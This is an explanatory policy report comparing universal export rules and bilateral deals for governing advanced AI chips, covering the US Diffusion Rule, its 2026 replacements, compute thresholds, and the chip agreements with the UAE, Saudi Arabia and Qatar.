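# Universal rules or bilateral deals for governing frontier AI chips

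## What is being governed, and what separates a rule from a deal?

Advanced AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading designs, and TSMC relies on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The few governments with authority over these companies can therefore influence who builds and runs the strongest AI systems. They can do this through a universal rule, a published standard that applies to all countries or buyers by stated criteria. Or they can use a bilateral deal, in which two governments, or a government and a company, negotiate terms of access that apply only to them.

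The United States has tried both. In January 2025 it published the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide rule for AI chips that sorted all countries into three groups. That May it announced it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it. In the meantime it signed deals with Gulf states and issued narrower rules for particular countries.

### The chips, and who has them

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and both training the model and running it come down to multiplying large grids of numbers together. An ordinary processor works through such multiplications a few at a time. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, with very fast memory next to them. The H100, which the American company Nvidia brought out in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. (The bit count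 is the number of binary digits that represent each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster and coarser.)

One such chip would take far too long to train a leading model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. At 16-bit precision, which developers commonly use for training, an H100 reaches at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over 300 years. Ten thousand chips would need about twelve days at peak speed, but longer in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Developers connect the chips with a very fast network to reduce this waiting. Training runs of 10²⁵ operations are no longer large by frontier standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports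 that the computing power used for frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold tenfold.

Answering a question with a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but the weights of a large model can fill the memory of several chips, and a developer with millions of users has to run many copies at once. Governments are therefore trying to control frontier compute, the large clusters of advanced chips that the most capable systems need for training and use.

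These clusters contain different makes of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI does this in its *AI Chip Owners* dataset by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it measures only peak speed, and a chip's usefulness also depends on the job it is doing.

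By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, roughly double New York City's consumption, and the buildings around them would draw about as much again. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

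Epoch AI counts chips by the company that owns them, wherever they are located, so the 71% indicates how much compute Washington could reach by regulating five American firms, not how much is in the United States. The estimate for Chinese companies also leaves out smuggled chips, which export controls are meant to stop.

The companies that use chips also don't always own them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies. OpenAI's share is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a ninth of the world total in January 2026, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A country can therefore have a serious AI developer without owning many chips, and a rule that covers only chip sales will miss customers who rent chips.

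The supply side is narrower still. Of the five makers whose chips Epoch AI tracks, four (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) are American and the fifth, Huawei, is Chinese. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon, have no commercial rival. A government that wanted a fully independent supply would have to reproduce the design work, the factories and the machines inside them. According to Ansari, compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable (clusters consume so much power), excludable (a state can withhold chips) and quantifiable (operations can be counted).

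Ansari also argues that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated. A strong treaty would probably need chips that can reliably meter their own use, which leading firms would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Ansari thinks manufacturing may not stay concentrated much longer than that.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export regulations. Its main instrument is the export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The regulations set out which items need a licence for which destinations and how BIS will treat an application. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome is open under "case-by-case review".

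This second setting can matter more than the licence requirement. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chance of getting one changed.

BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips count as advanced. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Using 16-bit operations gives the same result, because the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

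The top category of control covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls in that category if its "performance density", roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a maker could split a powerful design into smaller chips and sell the customer more of them.

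An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The November 2026 US rule on remote access applies above a total of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, which is a very small cluster next to OpenAI's 1.7 million.

The chips are made in Taiwan, so US export controls would matter little if they stopped at the American border. The foreign direct product rule extends them abroad. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* states that items companies make abroad with US technology may still be subject to US export regulations. The rule dates from 1959, and until 2019 it covered military items and satellites without much controversy, according to *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*. The US government applied it to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in August 2020 and later to China's access to advanced computing chips, according to Fox Business' *What is 'FDPR' and why is the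 US using it*.

Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes an AI chip and ships it to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the procedure for deciding whether the rule covers the chip as a series of questions, and the answer to any one of them can take the chip out of the rule.

1. Is the chip the direct product of US technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is? For an advanced AI chip the answer is practically always yes, because designers use American software and factories use American machines.
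2. Is the destination within the rule's country scope? For advanced computing chips the scope is the whole world, and the November 2026 rule kept it that way, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.
3. Do the regulations require a licence for that destination or that buyer? For Malaysia they have done so since November 2026, with an exception for buyers that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

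The United States claims authority over these chips everywhere but requires a licence only for some places. The requirement covers three groups of countries that the regulations list on security grounds, plus Malaysia and four other countries that BIS added in November. The three groups include the Gulf monarchies, which gives Gulf governments something to bargain for.

Exporters and foreign manufacturers raised objections when BIS revised the chip controls in 2023. Some warned that the rule's reach would push foreign firms to design products without American content. BIS declined to narrow the rule but promised to watch for this. Others thought many foreign manufacturers would break the rules by misunderstanding them, and BIS conceded that the burden on those manufacturers had grown. One commenter noted that Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting computing power in third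 countries. BIS shared this concern but had no rule to address it until three years later.

Ansari points out that these controls all rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and spot diversion, which means passing chips, or remote access to them, to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. The controls themselves do not provide that ability.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The government now prefers the new term in official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The rule on "American Super Intelligence Technology" that BIS (2026) announced that November covers ordinary AI chips and servers, and a footnote in it explains the change of term.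 The official term is unrelated to theorists' use of "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability.

### Rules and deals

Arguments about "rules versus deals" usually involve several questions at once. Are the terms general or specific to particular countries? Did one side impose them, or did the parties negotiate them? Do they create legal obligations, and for whom? The answers vary independently, and four examples cover the main combinations.

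| Example | Terms | Origin | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | General: every country, in three groups | Imposed by one state | US law, binding on exporters |
| Licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (November 2026) | Particular: countries by name | Imposed by one state | US law, binding on exporters |
| US deals with Gulf states (since May 2025) | Particular: the parties only | Negotiated by the parties | Depends on the text of each deal |
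| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | General: open to all states | Negotiated by many states | International law, binding on states that join |

The last row comes from another field because no treaty on AI chips exists, though some researchers have proposed one on the nuclear model.

The word "universal" causes the most confusion because it describes both the Diffusion Rule, which one state wrote for everyone, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state agreed to. The two differ in what happens when a state wants to withdraw. The United States abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. Protests from allies and industry contributed to that decision, but no other government had a vote. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, but the treaty still binds the others. Anyone who recommends a universal rule because it is predictable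 or legitimate should specify which kind they mean.

A rule made by one state can also become a shared one. In 2023 BIS planned to submit its chip controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export lists. If the members had adopted them, the controls would have become shared rules but not a treaty, because Wassenaar members make political commitments and each applies the list through its own law. So terms can be general and negotiated without being legally binding between states.

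General terms can treat countries unequally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, and the Diffusion Rule gave close allies much better access than other countries. Terms are general if a country can find its own place in the published text and knows that others in the same position get the same treatment. By that test, the November 2026 licence requirement is a borderline case. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) singles out five countries for a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, which sounds like a criterion. But the rule applies to a list of named countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add to it after consulting one other senior official, so other countries cannot tell from the list whether they will be added.

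In practice, imposing rules and negotiating also overlap. Even under the most general licensing rule, BIS officials decide on individual shipments to individual buyers and can attach conditions. The November rule warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export system. That warning gives governments good reason to open negotiations with the United States.

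"Legally binding" has two meanings here. A US export rule binds companies, including foreign ones, which face penalties for breaking it, but it does not commit the United States to anything toward the countries concerned. The kind of binding agreement that matters for AI safety creates obligations between states under international law. A memorandum between two governments may create no such obligations and still determine where a hundred thousand chips go. If the terms change, a party to a treaty can accuse another of breach and demand a remedy, while a buyer country that loses access under a revised licensing rule can only protest or offer something in exchange.

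## How would one worldwide rule for AI chips work?

Only the United States has published a worldwide rule for AI chips, the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. No exporter ever had to comply with it. But BIS put numbers on nearly everything in the rule, so readers can work out what a company in a given country could have bought in a given quarter.

### Why control every country?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licences for advanced AI chips in October 2022, for exports to China and to certain listed companies. A Chinese company could still set up a subsidiary in another country and buy chips there. In October 2023 BIS extended the requirement to more countries, and to companies anywhere with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Exporters still had to work out who owned their customers. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the BIS regulation known as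 the Diffusion Rule, cites public reports in its preamble that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in a range of places not covered by the controls.

The main argument for covering every country is that if the licence requirement applies only to listed countries, diversion moves to countries off the list, and the exporting state adds them after the chips have gone. Under a worldwide requirement, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would see the buyer, location and planned use of each large order before shipment. BIS thought some risk remained even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country.

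Later cases support this worry. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Singapore was not on any licence list until November 2026. In May 2026 BIS had to remind exporters that Chinese-owned companies need a licence outside China too. According to Quartz (2026), the reminder arose from the question of whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained high-end processors.

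The same cases are a reason not to rely too heavily on licences. Exporters have needed a licence to sell to Chinese-owned buyers abroad since 2023, and officials still suspect large-scale diversion. BIS learns from a licence application who is buying the chips, but not where the chips are a year later.

### Three groups of countries

Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer, its headquarters and its ultimate parent company were located.

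Eighteen partners got the widest exception. Ten were in the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company from one of these places could buy any number of chips there without a licence once it had signed a certificate promising not to pass them to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The exporter had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's orders added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

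BIS kept the existing presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo and for Macau. According to Johnson, the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

Every other country fell into a middle group. It included Poland, India, Israel, Switzerland, Brazil and the Gulf states.

BIS gave two criteria for the partner list. The government had to have measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to advance interests it shared with the United States. BIS did not publish an assessment of any country against these criteria. It left the European Union's other 17 members off the list, which split a single market in two. A Polish company could not have avoided this by building in Berlin, because BIS would still have considered where it was headquartered.

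### How the middle group could buy chips

BIS set all its limits in TPP. Dividing by the H100's 15,832 gives H100-equivalents.

**Small orders.** A company could receive 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that these chips did not count against national caps. The company had to buy directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent, so a company could not increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

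However, each unrelated company had its own allowance, so thirty-five shell companies with different owners on paper could have collected about 60,000 H100s in a year without a licence. Exporters had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), which would have given its investigators some leads, but this was still a wide gap in a rule meant to prevent diversion.

A company needed an ordinary licence for orders above the allowance. BIS would presume approval until the buyer's country reached its cap for 2025 to 2027, which was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. It would then refuse further applications. BIS would allocate the cap on a first-come basis. Each application needed a real purchase order and a licence generally lasted one year, so companies could not easily reserve a share for later. BIS planned to post the running totals online.

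The cap could as much as double, to about 100,000, if a country's government assured the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS included a list in the regulations for countries that had done this, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule.

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", a data-centre owner that BIS has vetted in advance. BIS created two kinds, with quite different limits.

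Only companies from the United States and the 18 partners could get *universal* status. One approval covered data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. A universal user could place at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside the partner group, and at most 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimated that 7% would likely come to hundreds of thousands of chips.

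*National* status was open to companies from any country not under embargo, and each approval covered one country. Instead of the percentages, each company had a ceiling that rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to stay about twelve months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Chips under national status did not count against the country's cap, and several companies in one country could hold the status.

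Both kinds of operator had to accept a good deal of intrusion. The conditions included:

- annual certification to a US government security standard for sensitive cloud systems, and server rooms without windows
- guards on patrol around the clock, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- screening of staff for ties to embargoed countries
- removal of Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment from the supply chain
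- a count of chips at every facility twice a year, and records open to BIS auditors

Applicants for national status also had to give BIS a customer list and explain how they would show that chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested using ping times, which measure how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a nearby secure server. The signal would take longer if the chip had been moved to another continent.

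### The control on model weights

A cap on chips does little good if someone can steal the finished model. The weights of a model that took thousands of chips several months to train can be copied quickly, and a thief can then run the model and remove its safeguards. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed-weight model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

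BIS would presume denial of license applications to export weights outside the partner countries. Companies from partner countries could still store weights in their own facilities in middle-group countries if those facilities met the security conditions. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that companies abroad trained on chips under US jurisdiction.

Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone can download them. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, because there would be little reason to steal them. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt. The control also let foreign customers use any model over the internet without holding its weights.

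### A Polish order for 60,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule as written and a Polish company wanted a data centre in Poland with 60,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Its chip order would total 60,000 × 15,832, or about 950 million TPP.

| Route | Most it could yield in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Partner exception | 0 | A location, headquarters and parent in a partner country |
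| Small-order exception | 1,700 | A certificate for the exporter |
| Ordinary licence, normal cap | 49,900, less what other Polish buyers had taken | A purchase order and BIS approval |
| Ordinary licence, raised cap | Up to 99,800, less what other Polish buyers had taken | The same, plus assurances from Warsaw |
| National validated end user | 120,000 in the first quarter, 270,000 in the last | Vetting, security conditions and an arrangement between the two governments |
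| Renting from a universal validated end user | Depends on the cloud company | A cloud company with enough chips worldwide |

The normal cap is too small for the order, which would exceed it by about 10,100 even if no other Polish company had received a licence since January 2025. The small-order exception would cover only 1,700 of those. The raised cap would be enough if BIS granted the full increase and other Polish buyers took less than 39,800 over the three years. The company would then need its government to make a deal and its competitors not to apply first.

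National status fits the company best. It would need only half of its ceiling in the first quarter of 2026 and would use none of Poland's cap. But it would need the Polish government's cooperation here too. BIS wrote in one passage that it "may" seek assurances from a government before granting national status, but in another it required an arrangement between governments. If either government cancelled the arrangement, the company could lose its status.

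The Polish company could also rent computing power in a data centre owned by an American company. If the owner were a universal validated end user, it could put 60,000 chips in Poland and stay within the 7% limit as long as it owned at least 857,000 worldwide. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest American owners averaged roughly two million each at the start of 2026, so several could have done this.

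On either of these last two routes, the company would face limits on how it could use its chips as well as on how many it could have. At peak speed, 60,000 H100s perform 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. Without permission, validated operators could not train a model covered by the weights control in a middle-group country, or rent out chips to a company from such a country for that kind of training. The Polish company could run models for customers and train smaller ones, but it could not use its own data centre to build a closed frontier model.

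### Objections, and what defenders could answer

Industry and US partners protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Countries like Poland, Israel and India had reason to resent their place in the middle group. Poland, a NATO ally, would have faced a cap that did not apply to neighboring Germany. The cap was also the same regardless of population. India and Luxembourg each got about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 14 Luxembourgers.

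As the table above shows, the rule left a large Polish project possible by at least two routes, and a company with national status could get more chips than Poland's whole ordinary cap. A defender could fairly cite this in answer to complaints about quantity, but it is a weaker answer to complaints about status, because all of those routes depended on Washington and German companies needed none of them. BIS also published no assessments, so the Polish government could not tell which of the two criteria it had failed or what would raise its status.

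Critics also objected to the complexity. The Commerce Department later called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", as Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026. BIS had estimated that all its changes would add only about 800 submissions to its workload, and most buyers of AI chips would never have needed more than the small-order exception. But the critics have the better case on the few companies that did need more, because those companies had to deal with two kinds of cap, two kinds of status, and a text that was inconsistent about when their government had to be involved.

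A third objection was that customers who could not get American chips would buy Chinese ones, giving China the market and the influence. How much this matters depends on how many good chips China can spare. If Chinese companies were buying Nvidia chips through foreign subsidiaries, they were evidently not satisfied with what they could get at home, so China cannot have had many left to export in 2025. BIS also discouraged the switch by requiring validated operators to give up advanced Chinese chips. The objection gets stronger with time, though, because a cap that lasts for years gives foreign buyers a reason to help a rival supplier grow.

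Alper and Nellis write that the rule would also have routed most purchases through a handful of American cloud companies. A universal user could have built in dozens of countries on one approval, while a Polish or Indian company would have needed a new one for each country.

### The announcement of May 2025

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May it announced that it would rescind the rule and its caps, not enforce them in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The new administration shared the worry about Chinese suppliers, and in the same announcement BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls.

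The announcement was a press release. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes it as a statement of non-enforcement and a planned rescission. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

This left exporters unsure which duties still applied. The Diffusion Rule had added a worldwide licence requirement to the older one for Chinese-owned companies abroad, so exporters could mistake a promise not to enforce the new requirement for permission to ignore the old one. After a year of uncertainty, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that the promise had never covered chips for those companies, because the requirement for them predated the Diffusion Rule.

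The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed steps the administration might take next: writing a stricter global licence without country groups, dropping the exception for small orders, aiming new controls at Southeast Asia and other smuggling routes, or negotiating directly with governments. Over the next year and a half, the administration tried some version of nearly all of them.

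### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 reporters obtained a draft replacement that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The draft dropped the partner group, so Germany and Japan would have needed licences like everyone else.

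The conditions rose with the size of the order, as Alper and Nellis describe them:

- Below 1,000 chips, a company could still need a licence. To avoid one, the exporter had to monitor the chips and the buyer had to run software that stopped them from linking into a cluster.
- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government had to give assurances to the United States.
- For up to 200,000, US export officials might also visit the site.
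- From 200,000 up, officials were considering a requirement that the buyer's country invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Reuters gave these steps as numbers of chips, but chips differ in computing power. Nvidia's GB300 is more than twice as fast as the H100. If the draft meant chips like the GB300, the top step began above 400,000 H100-equivalents, more than eight times the Diffusion Rule's national cap. The draft was therefore stricter than the Diffusion Rule for close allies and small buyers, but much more generous to a middle-group country willing to negotiate.

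The step at 200,000 makes the draft hard to classify. It was universal in that the same thresholds applied to every country, but a government would learn how much it had to invest, and in what, only by negotiating. The Commerce Department said that the model was its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and that officials were discussing "formalizing that approach". Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the draft could help against diversion and make the largest computing clusters more secure. He also thought its licence requirements were too broad and suspected that the administration wanted them as leverage over allies. Both judgements seem right, because the software lock and the site visits have an obvious use against smuggling, while investment in American data centres does not.

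The draft went no further. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's public agenda described the rule's purpose as replacing parts of the Diffusion Rule with a more streamlined framework. The agenda entry includes no investment terms, so only the timing and this shared purpose link the rule to the leaked draft.

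In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from two restricted country groups to a favoured one, which made more licence exceptions available to it. Under the current lists, the UAE appears to be free of the chip licence requirement that its Gulf neighbours face. BIS made the change through an ordinary amendment to its general regulations, although only the UAE benefits.

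### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS issued the replacement that did take effect. It was an interim final rule, which applies at once and takes public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

It mainly targets rented computing power in third countries, a gap BIS left in 2023. Suppliers now need a licence anywhere in the world if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

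That threshold, about 760 H100-equivalents, is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-group company buy each year without a licence. At peak speed, 760 H100s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. BIS has set the threshold well below what a frontier developer needs, so that a Chinese company would have to spread a serious training run over many sites.

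The rule also covers that tactic. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network as one system. The licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold, so an operator that bought them for local customers needs a licence if it later wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to Stan.

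All of this depends on what the supplier knows. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, but people set up front companies to hide that ownership.

The other large change is the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three more named countries, along with a restored requirement for the three older groups. BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on designers from the countries now subject to a licence requirement.

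BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule at the same time, including the caps, the validated statuses for trusted operators and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept a licence exception for companies that make or store chips, which keeps supply chains moving. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so it could bring back a global licence requirement without extending its jurisdiction.

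The November rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies is universal, so it applies to a data centre in Frankfurt as well as one in Kuala Lumpur. Its licence requirement for buying chips is selective and depends on a list of names. The Polish company from the earlier example can now order its 60,000 H100-equivalents without a licence, as long as it does not rent more than about 760 of them to Chinese customers. A Malaysian company needs a licence for the same order, but an American-owned data centre next door does not, provided that the supplier files its reports.

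## What do the bilateral chip deals contain?

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to the Gulf monarchies since 2023, and since May 2025 it has made chip deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Outsiders know the terms only from press releases, news reports and one regulation.

After governments sign a chip deal, Nvidia or a cloud company still needs a BIS licence to ship to a Gulf buyer, unless BIS changes its regulations. Most deals therefore have several parts. The governments sign a framework, BIS later issues licences to particular exporters, and the buyer's government promises investment, sometimes in a separate document. BIS normally keeps individual licences confidential, so the public can learn how many chips a country will get but not the conditions.

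### Microsoft and G42, 2024

The forerunner of the Gulf deals was an April 2024 contract in which Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and runs data centres. The companies did not announce a number of chips. G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft, rather than G42, would apply for licences.

The best-known security condition was that G42 divest from its supplier Huawei. G42 agreed to this to clear the way for the partnership, as Fortune (2025) reported. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would separate from China completely, although the UAE repeatedly promised to keep to the terms. The UAE did not have to invest in the United States in return. Instead, an American company invested in a Gulf one.

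Microsoft and G42 called their contract an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The companies wrote it in consultation with the US and UAE governments, but neither government signed it. It covered security, trade law and the responsible use of AI. The companies have not published the text.

The partnership continued after the change of administration in Washington. In September 2025 the Commerce Department gave Microsoft licences for more than 60,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE under "stringent" safeguards, according to Fortune (2025), as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment in the country. Microsoft counted these chips as A100 equivalents. The A100 is an older Nvidia model with a TPP of about 5,000, so the total was equivalent to about 19,000 H100s. Microsoft announced the licences the day after CBS broadcast an interview in which President Trump said the most advanced chips would not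 leave the United States.

### The announcements of May 2025

Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in the same week that BIS said it would drop the Diffusion Rule. On 15 May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Emirati state investor Mubadala, signed an agreement in Abu Dhabi to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. A campus of that size would draw about a quarter of the power that all the world's AI chips and their buildings drew in January 2026.

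Reuters, as relayed by The Jerusalem Post, reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would reportedly get about a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the rest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, estimated that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. It also estimated that more than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

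Lutnick promised "strong security guarantees" against diversion, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, but two days before the signing it was still unclear what conditions US officials would set.

For its part, the UAE agreed to invest in American AI infrastructure, but accounts differ on how much. The White House said in May that the UAE would build or finance US data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Later press reports described one dollar invested in the United States for each dollar of chips. BIS refers only to "matching investments". The difference could be large. If an Emirati data centre costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for chips, the UAE would owe $6 billion of investment if it had to match the chips and about $10 billion if it had to match the data centre.

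The chip deal is also part of a much larger pledge of around $1.4 trillion over ten years, according to Middle East Eye. The outlet found the Gulf states' loose investment pledges difficult to track and put the total for all three countries at tens of billions of dollars, while Lutnick claimed more than $3 trillion for the same trip.

The Saudi arrangement was vaguer than the UAE deal. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, ordered 18,000 Nvidia chips during the visit, and company announcements suggested that later sales would reach hundreds of thousands. By the autumn the United States had reportedly approved the first exports under the UAE deal, but talks with Saudi Arabia were moving slowly. Some US officials worried that China would get access to American technology through either country.

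### The licences of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each allowance equals more than 70,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for a whole country (50,000 through 2027), but less than the 100,000 that a single company with national validated status could have reached by the end of 2025.

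The 35,000 GB300s were also a small fraction of what the governments had discussed in May. Each draws roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so together they need about 70 megawatts, or under 2% of the planned campus's power.

Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. It wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details were still undecided when it announced the approvals. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the decision declined to describe the conditions.

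The statement contains no price either, and it mentions AI partnership agreements with both countries but not their terms. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington described Emirati investments in American data centres, energy, chip factories, manufacturing and critical minerals as parts of one long-term strategy. The UAE will find its matching commitment easier to meet if investments in minerals and factories count towards it.

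### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS turned the UAE's terms into a regulation. The regulation moved the UAE into group A:5, the most favoured group, which includes close allies such as Germany and Japan.

BIS was then enforcing the chip licence requirement only for certain restricted groups, and it exempted any country that was also in A:5. The move alone would have made chips licence-free for every company in the UAE. But according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted only these recipients:

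- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule doesn't limit how many chips these recipients can have, so G42 could now legally exceed Carnegie's figure of 400,000 if it had the money and could get the chips. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, another Emirati company.

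By the 2027 deadline, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" or apply for approval again. BIS did not explain what that would involve for a business from Abu Dhabi.

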